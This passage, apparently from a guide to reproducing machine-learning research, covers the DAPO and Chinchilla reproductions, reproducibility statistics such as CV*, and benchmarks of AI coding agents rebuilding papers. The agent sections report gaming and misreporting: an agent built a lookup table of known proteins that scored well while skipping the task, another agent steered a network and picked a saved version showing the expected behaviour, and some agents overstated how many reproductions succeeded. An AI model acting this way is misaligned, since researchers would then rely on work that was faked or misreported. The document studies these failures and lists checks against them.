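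The full system had a gap of 10.77% on the recommendation papers. Removing one component at a time raised the gap to 49.55% without running and debugging the code, 36.88% without the field's shared habits, and 21.77% without the comparison with cited papers. The pattern was the same for time series.

This does not quite show that somatic knowledge matters most. Code that crashes counts as a gap of 100%, so debugging would help a lot even if it taught the agent nothing subtle. The debugging loop also compared each run with the reported results and stopped once the gap was small enough, so the agent was partly aiming to match those results. However, human experts who judged the code's fidelity to the method and its settings gave it 8.49 out of 10 on average, against 6.23 for the earlier agent.

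In the agent's first drafts, 72% of the code for recommendation papers and 78% for time-series papers was copied or adapted from related papers. A researcher without the news classifier's code may therefore find most of the pieces in the repositories of the papers that the classifier's paper cites.

### DAPO and DeepSeek's missing details

Running the code matters especially in reinforcement learning, where training is often unstable. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained language models to reason through problems. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks them. Training then updates the model's weights to make the better answers more likely. This method raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, to 47% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions.

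In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get a similar result from the same starting model, but their first attempt reached only 30%. Other groups had also struggled, so the team suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details.

Their starting method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, four of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

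Yu and colleagues tracked answer length, reward, and entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. In their first attempt, entropy fell quickly and some groups of answers became nearly identical. They could not have detected a problem from the reward alone, because it rose steadily in most of their experiments but often had little relation to accuracy on questions outside the training set.

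They then added five changes, one after another. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

| Version | What changed | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 | |
| Overlong filtering | Training ignores answers that hit the length limit, instead of penalising them | 36 | +6 |
| Clip-Higher | Unlikely tokens can gain probability faster | 38 | +2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | The penalty grows gradually as an answer nears the limit | 41 | +3 |
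| Token-level loss | Every token counts equally, however long its answer | 42 | +1 |
| Dynamic sampling | Training skips questions that the model always or never gets right | 50 | +8 |

Because of how advantage is defined, every advantage is zero when all 16 answers to a question are correct, and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens more often as the model improves, so less of each batch is useful. The new version uses dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing questions until the batch is full of ones with both correct and incorrect answers.

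Clip-Higher changes the limit on how far each update can push a token's probability. The usual limit is 20% in either direction, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% can rise freely, because its limit would be 108%. Yu and colleagues thought that holding down unlikely tokens kept the model from exploring unusual answers, so they raised the limit on increases to 28%.

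The token-level loss corrects a similar imbalance. Plain GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Training therefore did too little to discourage long, repetitive answers.

The final score was 50%, compared with DeepSeek's 47%, and took half as many training steps. Yu and colleagues released the code and data, so others can start from a working method.

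The individual gains are less certain. They were measured with the changes made in one particular order, and a change might have helped more or less if it had come earlier. The smaller gains may also be noise. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on this test varied by up to 15% when only the evaluation's random seed changed. Yu and colleagues reduced that problem by averaging over 32 evaluations, but their table doesn't show how much the results vary between repeated training runs.

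*Part I* (2025) later tested the techniques in isolation and found that their benefits varied with the model and the problem length. The token-level loss worked well on base models but did little for models that had already been through alignment training, while Clip-Higher helped the aligned models. Overlong filtering helped on short and medium-length problems but not much on long ones. Two techniques together were enough to beat more complicated recipes, and one of them was the token-level loss, which adds only one point in the table above.

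Matching DeepSeek's score did not recover DeepSeek's method either. The current text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives settings for the first reinforcement-learning stage of the main model and calls the clipping limit crucial. DeepSeek set it to 10, which would let a token's probability rise from 1% to 11% in one update, compared with 1.28% in DAPO. DeepSeek also kept a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which Yu and colleagues removed. The settings behind the 47% may have differed from both. Yu and colleagues were right that the usual limit was too tight, and they showed that this kind of training can reach DeepSeek's score, which is often what a later researcher needs to know.

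### The Chinchilla check

Sometimes the method is easy to program but the data are missing. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published an influential paper on how to divide a computing budget between a larger language model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best division in three ways, all of which suggested that model size and training text should grow at roughly the same rate. They then trained a model called Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter (weight).

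The third method fits a formula to the results of the training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. The other two terms shrink at rates set by α and β as the model and the training text grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to repeat this fit at the research group Epoch AI. They did not have the results of the training runs, but the paper included a scatter plot with a point for each model, so they recovered the data from the plot:

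1. They downloaded the paper as a PDF and converted it to SVG, a format that stores a drawing as a list of shapes with positions and colours.
2. They found the group of points in the file and read each point's position and colour.
3. They used the labels on the axes to turn positions into model sizes and amounts of computation.
4. They used the plot's colour scale to turn colours into losses.

The recovered values are not exact. The vertical axis had no tick marks, so the team assumed that each label was centred on its value. The colour scale had only 256 colours, which limited the precision of the losses to about 0.01. They recovered 245 points and left out five outliers with unusually high losses. Because this exclusion was a guess, they repeated the analysis with the outliers included. The estimates became less certain, but the published fit was still poor.

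| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla. The new formula implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods.

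Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes, the simpler of which was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its LaTeX source gave 0.2849. With 100 billion training tokens, that difference changes the data term by about 13%. By the team's measure of fit, using the unrounded values closed 87% of the gap between the published formula and the best one.

The rest came from a bug. Hoffmann and colleagues had used an optimiser, a program that adjusts the formula's constants step by step until the error stops shrinking. They had averaged the error over the data points instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this after Epoch AI published its first version.

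The original paper by Hoffmann and colleagues gave a suspiciously narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that governs the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, when the paper had probably used fewer than 500. The interval was too narrow because the optimiser had hardly moved from its starting values when the uncertainty was estimated.

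*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested how the results held up under various changes and confirmed the original paper's main advice. Although one formula failed to reproduce, correcting it brought the original paper's third method into agreement with the other two. The exact ratio of tokens to parameters remains uncertain at larger scales. For training runs of at least 10^26 operations, the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

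### A text detector that the paper and code describe differently

Released code can also leave gaps. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, rebuilt a system that Przybyla and colleagues had entered in a 2023 competition. The competition's two tasks, each in English and Spanish, were to tell human writing from machine-generated text and to identify which language model had written a text. The system combined a fine-tuned language model with measures of how predictable each word was.

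Skurla and colleagues worked mainly from the paper and used the released code to check details, but the two differed. The paper describes a random split between training and validation texts, while the code splits them by topic. The paper gives a rule for stopping training early, but the code always trains for 20 passes. The code also compares words within five positions of each other when it computes grammatical features, which the paper doesn't mention.

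Neither the code nor a full list had been released for one set of linguistic features. Two Spanish language models were no longer available in November 2025, so Skurla and colleagues used the closest ones they could find.

They compared their results with the paper's using macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and weights every class equally. They also ran the released code after replacing the Spanish models and adding the stopping rule. "Hybrid" below is the main system, and "Hybrid+" adds word frequency and grammar features.

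| Task | System | Paper | Released code | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine, English | Hybrid | 0.740 | 0.603 | 0.810 |
| | Hybrid+ | 0.810 | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Human or machine, Spanish | Hybrid | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.717 |
| | Hybrid+ | 0.710 | 0.655 | 0.743 |
| Which model, English | Hybrid | 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.584 |
| | Hybrid+ | 0.570 | 0.544 | 0.586 |
| Which model, Spanish | Hybrid | 0.620 | 0.534 | 0.592 |
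| | Hybrid+ | 0.610 | 0.553 | 0.567 |

The rebuild's scores differed from the paper's by 0.008 to 0.070 and were higher in five of the eight cases. The released code scored lower than the paper in all eight, by 0.018 to 0.137. The rebuild came closer to the paper in seven cases, with an average gap of 0.031 compared with 0.064 for the released code. Skurla and colleagues note that the released code may not be the version used in the competition. If so, running it is no more reliable than rebuilding the method from the paper.

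### Deciding whether a rebuild matches

Whether gaps of this size count as a match depends on the criterion. Few reproductions meet the strictest one, an identical value. Belz and colleagues collected 549 pairs of original and reproduced scores from NLP papers. In 36 cases the reproduction produced no score, and of the remaining 513 pairs, only 77 were identical. That is 15% of the 513. Belz and colleagues give it as 14%, and later papers repeat the figure, but 14% is the share of all 549 pairs.

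For rebuilt methods, the share of identical pairs is probably even lower than 15%, since many of the pairs come from rerunning released code. In one of the reviewed studies, a master's student reran the code of ten papers and got 60 identical scores, which seem to be among the 77 identical pairs. Without that study, about 4% of the pairs would be identical.

Of the 436 reproduced scores that differed from the originals, 258 (59%) were worse and 178 were better. About three-fifths of the differences were larger than 1% of the original score, and about a quarter were larger than 5%. Belz and colleagues could not explain why reproductions under the same conditions were so often worse. Authors may tend to publish their luckiest run, or the people reproducing the work may make mistakes. In either case, it is normal for a rebuild to score slightly below the original.

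Matching the original result exactly may not be desirable, because an exact copy also reproduces the original's mistakes. Belz and colleagues describe a team that recreated six systems from a 2018 competition on understanding arguments. One score was identical, the others were within 0.036 of the originals, and the ranking was the same. The scores were much lower when the team ran the systems on a corrected version of the data, without clues that had accidentally given away answers.

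A looser criterion is whether the rebuild supports the same conclusion. Readers often care about this, but a rebuild can fail this test even when the numbers match. Chen and colleagues tested BaryScore, one of the translation-grading programs, whose developers had reported that it beat an older program, MoverScore. The figures below are average correlations with human ratings for the best version of each program.

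| | BaryScore | MoverScore | BaryScore's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 data, reported | 0.773 | 0.704 | 0.069 |
| 2015 data, reproduced | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.004 |
| 2016 data, reported | 0.721 | 0.657 | 0.064 |
| 2016 data, reproduced | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.000 |

BaryScore's results held up well, but most of its lead disappeared because MoverScore did much better than competing papers had reported. A researcher who checked only BaryScore's results would have called the reproduction successful. It is therefore worth rebuilding at least one of a paper's baselines as well as its method.

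A fixed tolerance, such as one percentage point, is easy to apply and hard to dispute afterwards, but the right size differs between experiments. One point is loose for a classifier tested on 8,000 articles and meaningless for a single run on AIME, where the smallest possible difference is 3.3 points.

The spread over random seeds gives a tolerance that fits the experiment. The researcher trains the rebuild several times, changing only the seed, and asks whether the published score could plausibly be another run of the same program. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 95% of new runs should fall within

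m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where m is the mean of the n runs, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from a standard statistical table. For five runs this is about three standard deviations on either side of the mean. For three runs it is about five, because three runs say so little about the true spread.

Skurla and colleagues trained their rebuild with three seeds, so this test works on their results. In the English human-or-machine task, Hybrid averaged 0.788 with a standard deviation of 0.034. The interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.96, which includes the paper's 0.740. In the Spanish which-model task, Hybrid averaged 0.589 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.60 and excludes the paper's 0.620. The English gap is the largest in their table but could be chance, while the smaller Spanish gap probably has a real cause, perhaps the replaced Spanish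 models. By this test, five of the eight published scores match.

Passing the test is weak evidence of a successful reproduction when scores vary widely between runs. For Hybrid+ in the English human-or-machine task, the standard deviation was 0.077, so almost any score above 0.41 would fall within the interval. More runs would help, but they may be too expensive for large models.

The spread can also be larger than the effects researchers are trying to measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs of the same 35-billion-parameter model differed more in accuracy from each other than from runs with different data or training recipes. But the model reasoned in the same language all three times, and the length of its reasoning hardly changed. When accuracy is this noisy, steadier measurements like these can be a better check on a rebuild.

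### The coefficient of variation

Reproductions use different scales, so it would help to have one number for how closely their results agree. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, proposed a version of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It has a correction for small samples:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of scores, including the original, and m is their mean. The standard deviation s* also has a correction, because the usual formula gives values that are too low on average for small samples. A lower CV* means closer agreement, and zero means all the scores are identical. *RecourseBench* (2026), a set of reproductions that uses CV* instead of a pass mark, gives the same formula.

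If a paper reports 80.0 and the rebuild scores 77.0, the mean is 78.5 and the usual standard deviation is 2.12. Dividing the standard deviation by 0.798, the correction for two scores, gives an s* of 2.66. Dividing s* by the mean gives 3.39%, and multiplying that by 1 + 1/8 gives a CV* of 3.81. Leaving out the correction to the standard deviation would give 3.04.

With only two scores, CV* is almost the same as the percentage difference, because the corrections nearly cancel out. It is always 0.997 times the difference divided by the mean. Here, the difference of 3.0 divided by the mean of 78.5 is 3.82%. Belz advises using at least three scores, since two give an unreliable estimate of the spread.

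CV* becomes more informative with more reproductions. For one version of the essay-grading program mentioned earlier, Belz found eight F1 scores between 0.680 and 0.732, which give a CV* of 3.8. For comparison, she calculated CV* for seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. The CV* was only 2.6, even though the weighings were up to 30 years apart and the museum had cleaned the ring in acid in between.

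For the essay-grading scores, comparing two runs explains more than the CV*, a single number that can hide a pattern. Four of the eight scores were 0.680 or 0.681, and the other four were between 0.722 and 0.732. One researcher got both 0.680 and 0.722 from the same code and seed by running the code first on a Mac and then in a Docker container, which packages a program with its software environment.

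CV* also depends on where the scale starts. In Belz's example, two studies using human ratings from 1 to 7 had a CV* of 11.0. Subtracting 1 from every rating, so that the scale starts at zero, raised it to 13.2. She recommends this adjustment, but it doesn't help with accuracy, which already starts at zero. If the 80.0 and 77.0 above are accuracies, the same results expressed as error rates are 20.0 and 23.0, and the CV* rises from 3.8 to 13.9. CV* values are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same kind of score.

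Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, extended the approach to other kinds of results. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) describes it as using CV* for single scores, correlation for sets of scores, and agreement statistics for labels. For conclusions, QRA++ measures the share of findings that the reproduction confirms, counting each ranking of two systems as one finding.

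The text detector is an example of this last measure. The paper ranks Hybrid against Hybrid+ on four tasks. The rebuild matches two of the four rankings on its first run and three when its results are averaged over three seeds.

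## Using AI coding agents to rebuild a method

A researcher can hand much of this rebuilding to an AI coding agent, a language model that can write files, run commands and read the output over hundreds of rounds. In two studies from autumn 2026, an attempt cost between $12 and $31 on average, depending on the task. But most attempts to rebuild machine-learning methods without the original code failed, and some agents scored well by doing something other than what the paper describes.

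### What an agent receives and how its work is graded

In the RECLAIM benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues gave each agent a paper's source text, its supplement, links to whatever its authors had released, and a target result. For the paper that introduced SharpZO, a way to adapt image-and-text models to new tasks, the target was the method's 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. For each paper, the team picked the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim. They withheld the experiment's settings, so the agent had to work them out from the paper.

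The agent had up to 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. It had to install the software, write or repair the code, book the hardware and run the experiment, then report what it had run and whether the result matched.

A second language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, then graded the run from 0 to 10. It treated the agent's report as unproven, traced each number to the command that produced it, and could recompute scores from saved outputs. A score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction. A run got a zero if the agent copied the target from the paper or wrote it into the code as a constant. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the model's scores. The model's "reproduced" verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82.

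When the target was a specific value and the paper gave no tolerance, the agent's result had to be within 5% of that value. For the news classifier, which had a reported accuracy of 92%, any accuracy from 87.4% to 96.6% would pass. That is much looser than the one-point tolerance suggested earlier.

An agent that can see the published result can adjust its code until it gets the same number. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, which tested agents on social-science papers. They gave the agents the original data and a description of the methods, but not the paper, its code or its results. However, without the published numbers, an agent has less to check its code against.

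An older way of grading gives credit for parts of a method. PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025) asked agents to rebuild 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code, and graded them against detailed checklists written with the papers' authors. An agent can score 50% on these checklists without fully reproducing any paper. PaperBench's original scores are now of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

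### Success with and without the authors' code

Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents once on each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The table shows how many papers each agent reproduced.

| Agent | Code, data and weights (34 papers) | No weights (33 papers) | No code (33 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) |
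| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

The best result in each column falls from left to right, but only DeepSeek's own results follow that pattern. For the four agents together, missing weights barely changed the success rate, while missing code cut it by more than half. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 26% to 58% for the 41% and about 7% to 31% for the 15%.

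The first column is no better, perhaps partly because released files cause mistakes of their own. Agents measured the wrong model, dataset or test split in 18 of the 136 runs where everything was available, compared with 9 of the 132 where they had to train the model themselves.

Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to check how common each release level was among 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The model fully verified 687 of them. Of those 687, 33% had code, data and weights, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% lacked code. Another 5% depended on something unavailable, and 5% had no experiments to reproduce.

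These shares are much higher than those Hicsonmez and colleagues found for the same conference, where 49% of papers had code and 17% had weights. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. SharpZO counts as having weights because it builds on CLIP, a public model. The 313 papers that the language model could not fully verify may also have released less. The program Hicsonmez and colleagues used, as noted earlier, probably missed some repositories. A researcher who needs the authors' own trained model should expect a share closer to 17%.

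RECLAIM did not test the strongest models available. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so their results are best read as a lower bound on what agents could do in September 2026. Scores on this kind of work can rise quickly. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun released code, no agent did better than 21% in 2024, but a model released late the next year reached 78%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The benchmark's maintainers then declared it solved. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work, so it is easier than even the first column above.

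Rebuilding a method is still hard for stronger models, at least outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, has 93 tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. Each agent receives a paper, a description of the experiment and the scientific software, and must write a program that regenerates the evidence for the paper's claim. The benchmark tested ten set-ups, including ones with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best average score was 59%, but no set-up scored above 90% on more than 13 tasks, and 71 tasks were not solved by any of them. Agents often built and ran a plausible model, then failed to show that its results supported the claim. Much of the difficulty may come from specialised simulators that an NLP researcher wouldn't use, so these figures don't transfer directly to the news classifier.

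*Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy site, reports a more favourable result from a test on scientific machine-learning papers. The agent first turned each claim in a paper into a target, and could finish only when its files contained evidence for every target. All 12 runs passed, matching 158 targets in total. However, the test covered only four papers, and repeated runs on the same paper set different targets and varied in how closely they matched its numbers. The procedure looks useful, but a perfect score is weaker evidence when the agent sets the targets than when someone else does.

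### Where attempts go wrong

Agents in RECLAIM rarely failed for lack of computing time, so more hardware would probably have helped them little. Failed attempts used 29% of their GPU budget on average. In the 48 runs with the largest budget, 96 hours, the agents used only 6% of that time, and one run succeeded.

The most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents did this in 63 of the 400 runs, 38 of them on papers without code. One paper reported 61.4% accuracy for a standard baseline and 65.9% for its new method. MiniMax's version of the baseline reached only 54.2%, so the agent should have looked for a bug. It kept building on that baseline, even though its best score for the new method was by then 40.8%, about 25 points below the paper's.

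In another 46 runs the agent carried out the wrong experiment. In one, DeepSeek was supposed to test a specific technique for analysing a network, but chose a different one because it was the "cleanest to implement". A further 76 runs followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Nobody repeated those experiments by hand on the same machines, so it isn't clear how many misses were due to the agent, to chance, or to an error in the paper.

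The agents' own reports were unreliable. They listed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax's reports listed 43, of which the grader's count was 10. DeepSeek's reports listed too few, 19 compared with the 27 that the grader confirmed.

Of the 73 successful runs, 58 used the authors' main script where there was one. When an agent in a successful run had to rebuild a component, it compared the component with a figure in the paper before using much GPU time.

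Agents could also be good at finding bugs in released code. The training script for the TAMI method accepted a setting of 0.9 but never passed it to the model, which silently used 0.5. Muse Spark found and fixed the bug, and its five training runs averaged 98.90, compared with 98.89 in the paper.

Another repair shows that a match can be weak evidence. LayerNorm Scaling changes how language models are built, but the released code never applied it because an option was misnamed. DeepSeek fixed the option and trained a small model with and without LayerNorm Scaling. The scores below are perplexities, so lower is better.

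| | With the method | Without it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 25.76 | 26.73 | 0.97 |
| Agent | 24.93 | 25.07 | 0.14 |

The run counts as a reproduction because 24.93 is within 5% of 25.76. Both scores without the method are also within that range, so an agent that had missed the bug could have trained an ordinary model and passed, as long as nobody examined the code. Most of the improvement has also disappeared, though this might be chance because the agent trained each version only once. Still, a researcher who wanted to know whether the method works would learn more from the last column than from the verdict.

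### Good scores from the wrong program

*REPROBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents can rebuild from a description alone, to find out whether withholding code, as some developers do to prevent misuse, keeps a tool's abilities out of reach. The tests covered one function from each of three biological AI tools: ProteinMPNN, RFdiffusion3, and a closed tool for designing molecules, which the paper does not name.

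Each agent received training data and either the paper's abstract or the full paper. It had 12 hours on one mid-range GPU, could use the internet only to install software packages, and was free to choose any design. The team then scored the agent's tool on hidden tests and divided its score by the original tool's score. This ratio, called the reproduction fidelity, is 100% when the two tools score the same.

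The table gives the average of three attempts in percent, first with the abstract and then with the full paper.

| Agent | Closed tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6, 100.7 | 101.0, 109.5 | 19.6, 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8, 99.5 | 82.1, 90.5 | 101.1, 99.6 (lookup tables) |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7, 99.2 | 87.1, 92.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5, 99.9 | 67.9, 76.7 | 2.1, 18.2 |

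All four agents matched the closed tool, even with only the abstract. However, they were judged on an easy measure, the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid. The original scored 97.5%, so a perfect score would give a fidelity of only 102.6%. For ProteinMPNN, only Claude Opus 5 matched the original. The full paper raised the average over the four agents from 84.5% to 92.2%, a modest gain given how much more a paper contains than its abstract.

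RFdiffusion3 was the most complex tool, and no agent clearly reproduced it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 100%, but in each attempt, 86% to 98% of the protein structures it returned were nearly identical to known ones. It had built a lookup table, a program that retrieves stored answers, instead of training a model to generate new structures, as the task required. The scores were high because the measure tested only whether each structure could plausibly fold, and natural structures usually can. The team caught the problem because they also compared the outputs with a database of known proteins.

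The low cost might also have raised suspicion. These attempts averaged $4.58 each, while Claude Opus 5 spent $54.28 on the same task. Claude's two best attempts reached 58% and 60%, but nearly all of their structures lacked a feature that 98 of the original tool's 100 structures had. Both attempts produced mostly one narrow type of output, which may be easier to get right.

A fidelity above 100% does not mean that the agent built a better tool. Claude's best version of ProteinMPNN scored 112.5%, but Claude was instructed to maximise that one measure, which the original authors had less reason to do. Nobody tested the tool's other uses. The agents were also free to invent their own designs, so even a fair match shows only that they reproduced what the tool does, not necessarily how it works. That may not matter to someone who needs a replacement tool, but it matters to someone who needs a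 baseline, because a results table that names a published method should report results from that method.

Scores below 100% also need careful interpretation. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the original training code within the same 12-hour limit, it reached 89% on ProteinMPNN and 0% on RFdiffusion3. Two of the agents that fell short on ProteinMPNN therefore did about as well as the original code. For RFdiffusion3, 12 hours may be too short.

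Similar shortcuts occur in machine learning. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 papers. They removed one results figure from each paper and gave an agent an hour and a seventh of a GPU to recreate it, on a smaller scale if necessary. One figure showed whether a game-playing program could apply the skills it had learned to new tasks. Claude's best attempt included a ready-made library of the necessary skills, so the program didn't have to learn anything. In another case, GPT-5.5 steered a small network towards the expected behaviour, then picked a saved version that showed it.

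Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a fairly small model that plans the work and delegates the programming to GPT-5.5, to do better. On papers outside its training set, it scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds to warn against such failures barely helped, so a researcher should not rely on a carefully worded prompt to prevent shortcuts.

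The grader in that study was a language model, and its agreement with human experts was only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Two experts agreed with each other at only 0.30. The team deliberately picked cases on which two automatic graders disagreed, so agreement is probably better on ordinary cases. Still, people evidently differ on what makes a good rebuild, so it helps to write down the criteria before starting.

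### Memorised code

An agent may also succeed because the original code was in its language model's training data. To check for this, Muthupandiyan and colleagues used another model to search the records of all 72 attempts for details that the agent could not have taken from its materials. It found clear signs of recall in seven attempts and possible signs in 17. All seven clear cases involved ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022 and has been widely copied.

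They also measured how much of each agent's code matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens. The highest average was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 working on ProteinMPNN from the abstract. For RFdiffusion3 it was never above 0.3%, and the closed tool had no public code to compare against.

Neither check is conclusive, because the model that read the records was weaker than the agents it judged, and an agent can remember how a program works without repeating it word for word. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call the evidence moderate and do not estimate how much memory contributed to the scores.

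Code that an agent remembers from training might make a baseline more faithful to the original. But it would invalidate a test of whether the paper describes its method fully, and it could bring in code whose licence the researcher hasn't checked. An agent's success with a famous method is also a poor guide to how it will do with an obscure one, because it may have memorised the famous method's code. The news classifier's original code was never posted, so the agent is less likely to have memorised it and more likely to need the paper.

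### Checks before using an agent's rebuild as a baseline

If an agent reports that it has rebuilt the news classifier and reached 91.5%, the researcher should make the following checks before putting that number in a results table. The first check has to start before the agent begins work.

1. Keep the target back. Remove the 92% from the agent's copy of the paper and block access to other copies, but leave in the score of a simpler baseline so that the agent has something to test its code against.
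2. Look at that simpler baseline first, as with a hand-written rebuild. If the agent's version is several points off, the main result means little whatever it is.
3. Delete all the outputs and trained models, then run everything again on a clean machine with no network connection. *PAPERBENCHX* grades only what such a rerun produces. For the classifier this means paying for a second training run.
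4. Follow one test article through the code to its predicted label. Look for stored answers, test articles in the training data, and scores that the program reads from a file. In nine RECLAIM runs, the agent's main failure was to report a number that had come with the authors' code.
5. Try new material. A few hundred articles published after the agent finished cannot be in a lookup table. Accuracy may fall somewhat because the news has changed, but it should not collapse.
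6. Switch off the part that makes the method distinctive and train again. If the score barely moves, that part may not be working. The paper may report the same comparison, which would show how large the difference should be.
7. Read the list of simplifications, and ask for one if the agent didn't write it. Agents that stop early tend to leave methods undertrained. If the rebuild had stopped at 88%, a new system with 90% would seem to beat the baseline while scoring two points below the published result.
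8. Run the agent more than once. With the full RFdiffusion3 paper, Claude Opus 5's three attempts scored 7%, 60% and 1%. Choose between attempts by their accuracy on validation articles, as with any other guess.

If every attempt fails, the researcher learns little about the original paper. Falck and colleagues were confident that several of the results Faraday failed on were sound, and they do not treat any of its failures as evidence against the published work.

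## Replacing training data that cannot be obtained

The earlier sections cover cases where the researcher has the right data to train and test on. A student who cannot pay for the news archive has to train the classifier on other data. The options depend on why the original data are unavailable.

### Five reasons that data are missing

Some authors never release their data. If they describe how they collected them, the researcher can repeat the collection:

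1. List every rule in the description, with its numbers.
2. Where a rule lacks a number, choose one that makes the totals agree with those in the paper.
3. Collect from the same kind of source and, if possible, the same years.
4. Check the result against the paper's statistics, as with a downloaded dataset.
5. Train a small model with and without each filter to find out which rules matter.

If the description is too vague for that, the researcher needs a public dataset as a stand-in. It should resemble the original in whatever makes the task hard, which may matter more than matching its size. For the news classifier, that means articles of similar length with topics at a similar level of detail, since sorting articles into five broad topics is much easier than sorting them into 20. Published scores from other systems on the same dataset also help, because they show how hard it is.

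Other datasets consist only of identifiers, such as web addresses or social-media post IDs, and users have to download the items themselves. *LAION-400M* (2021), for example, offers 400 million image addresses and a program for fetching the images. Such datasets shrink as people delete posts and websites close. *LiT* (2021) used a set of 12 million captioned images, of which only 10 million were left because some addresses had expired.

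The losses may not be random either. Platforms probably delete abusive posts more often than harmless ones, so a hate-speech dataset may lose the most posts from the class it was meant to study. A researcher should download the items at once, record how many are left, compare the share of each class with the published figures, and retrain the baselines on what remains. If test items have disappeared, the published accuracy no longer applies, and the researcher could ask the authors to run the rebuilt program on their complete copy.

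Owners sometimes withdraw a dataset for legal reasons. In December 2023, the nonprofit LAION took its image datasets offline after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in the largest one. LAION released a version without those links in August 2024. Old copies of a withdrawn dataset may still circulate, but using one could be illegal. It is safer to use a cleaned version and name it in the results or, if none exists, to treat the data as never released.

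The missing data may be for sale. The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania licenses many standard speech and text corpora, and some news archives are licensed in a similar way. Before buying, the researcher should check whether their university already has a copy, whether the edition matches the one used in the paper, and what the licence allows. Someone who already has a licence might also agree to run the researcher's rebuilt code on the data.

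Privacy law can confine data to a secure site. The researcher then has to send the program to that site or log in and work there.

### Sending code to the data

Gardner, Brooks and colleagues (2018), in *MORF*, describe a platform for research on online university courses. It held data from more than 200 courses, but privacy rules prevented the universities from sharing student records. An experiment on the platform goes like this:

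1. The researcher submits the experiment as a Docker image, the file from which a container runs.
2. The researcher writes a short controller script that lists the stages of the experiment. One example has five lines, which extract features from the training and test courses, train a model for each course, test it and score it.
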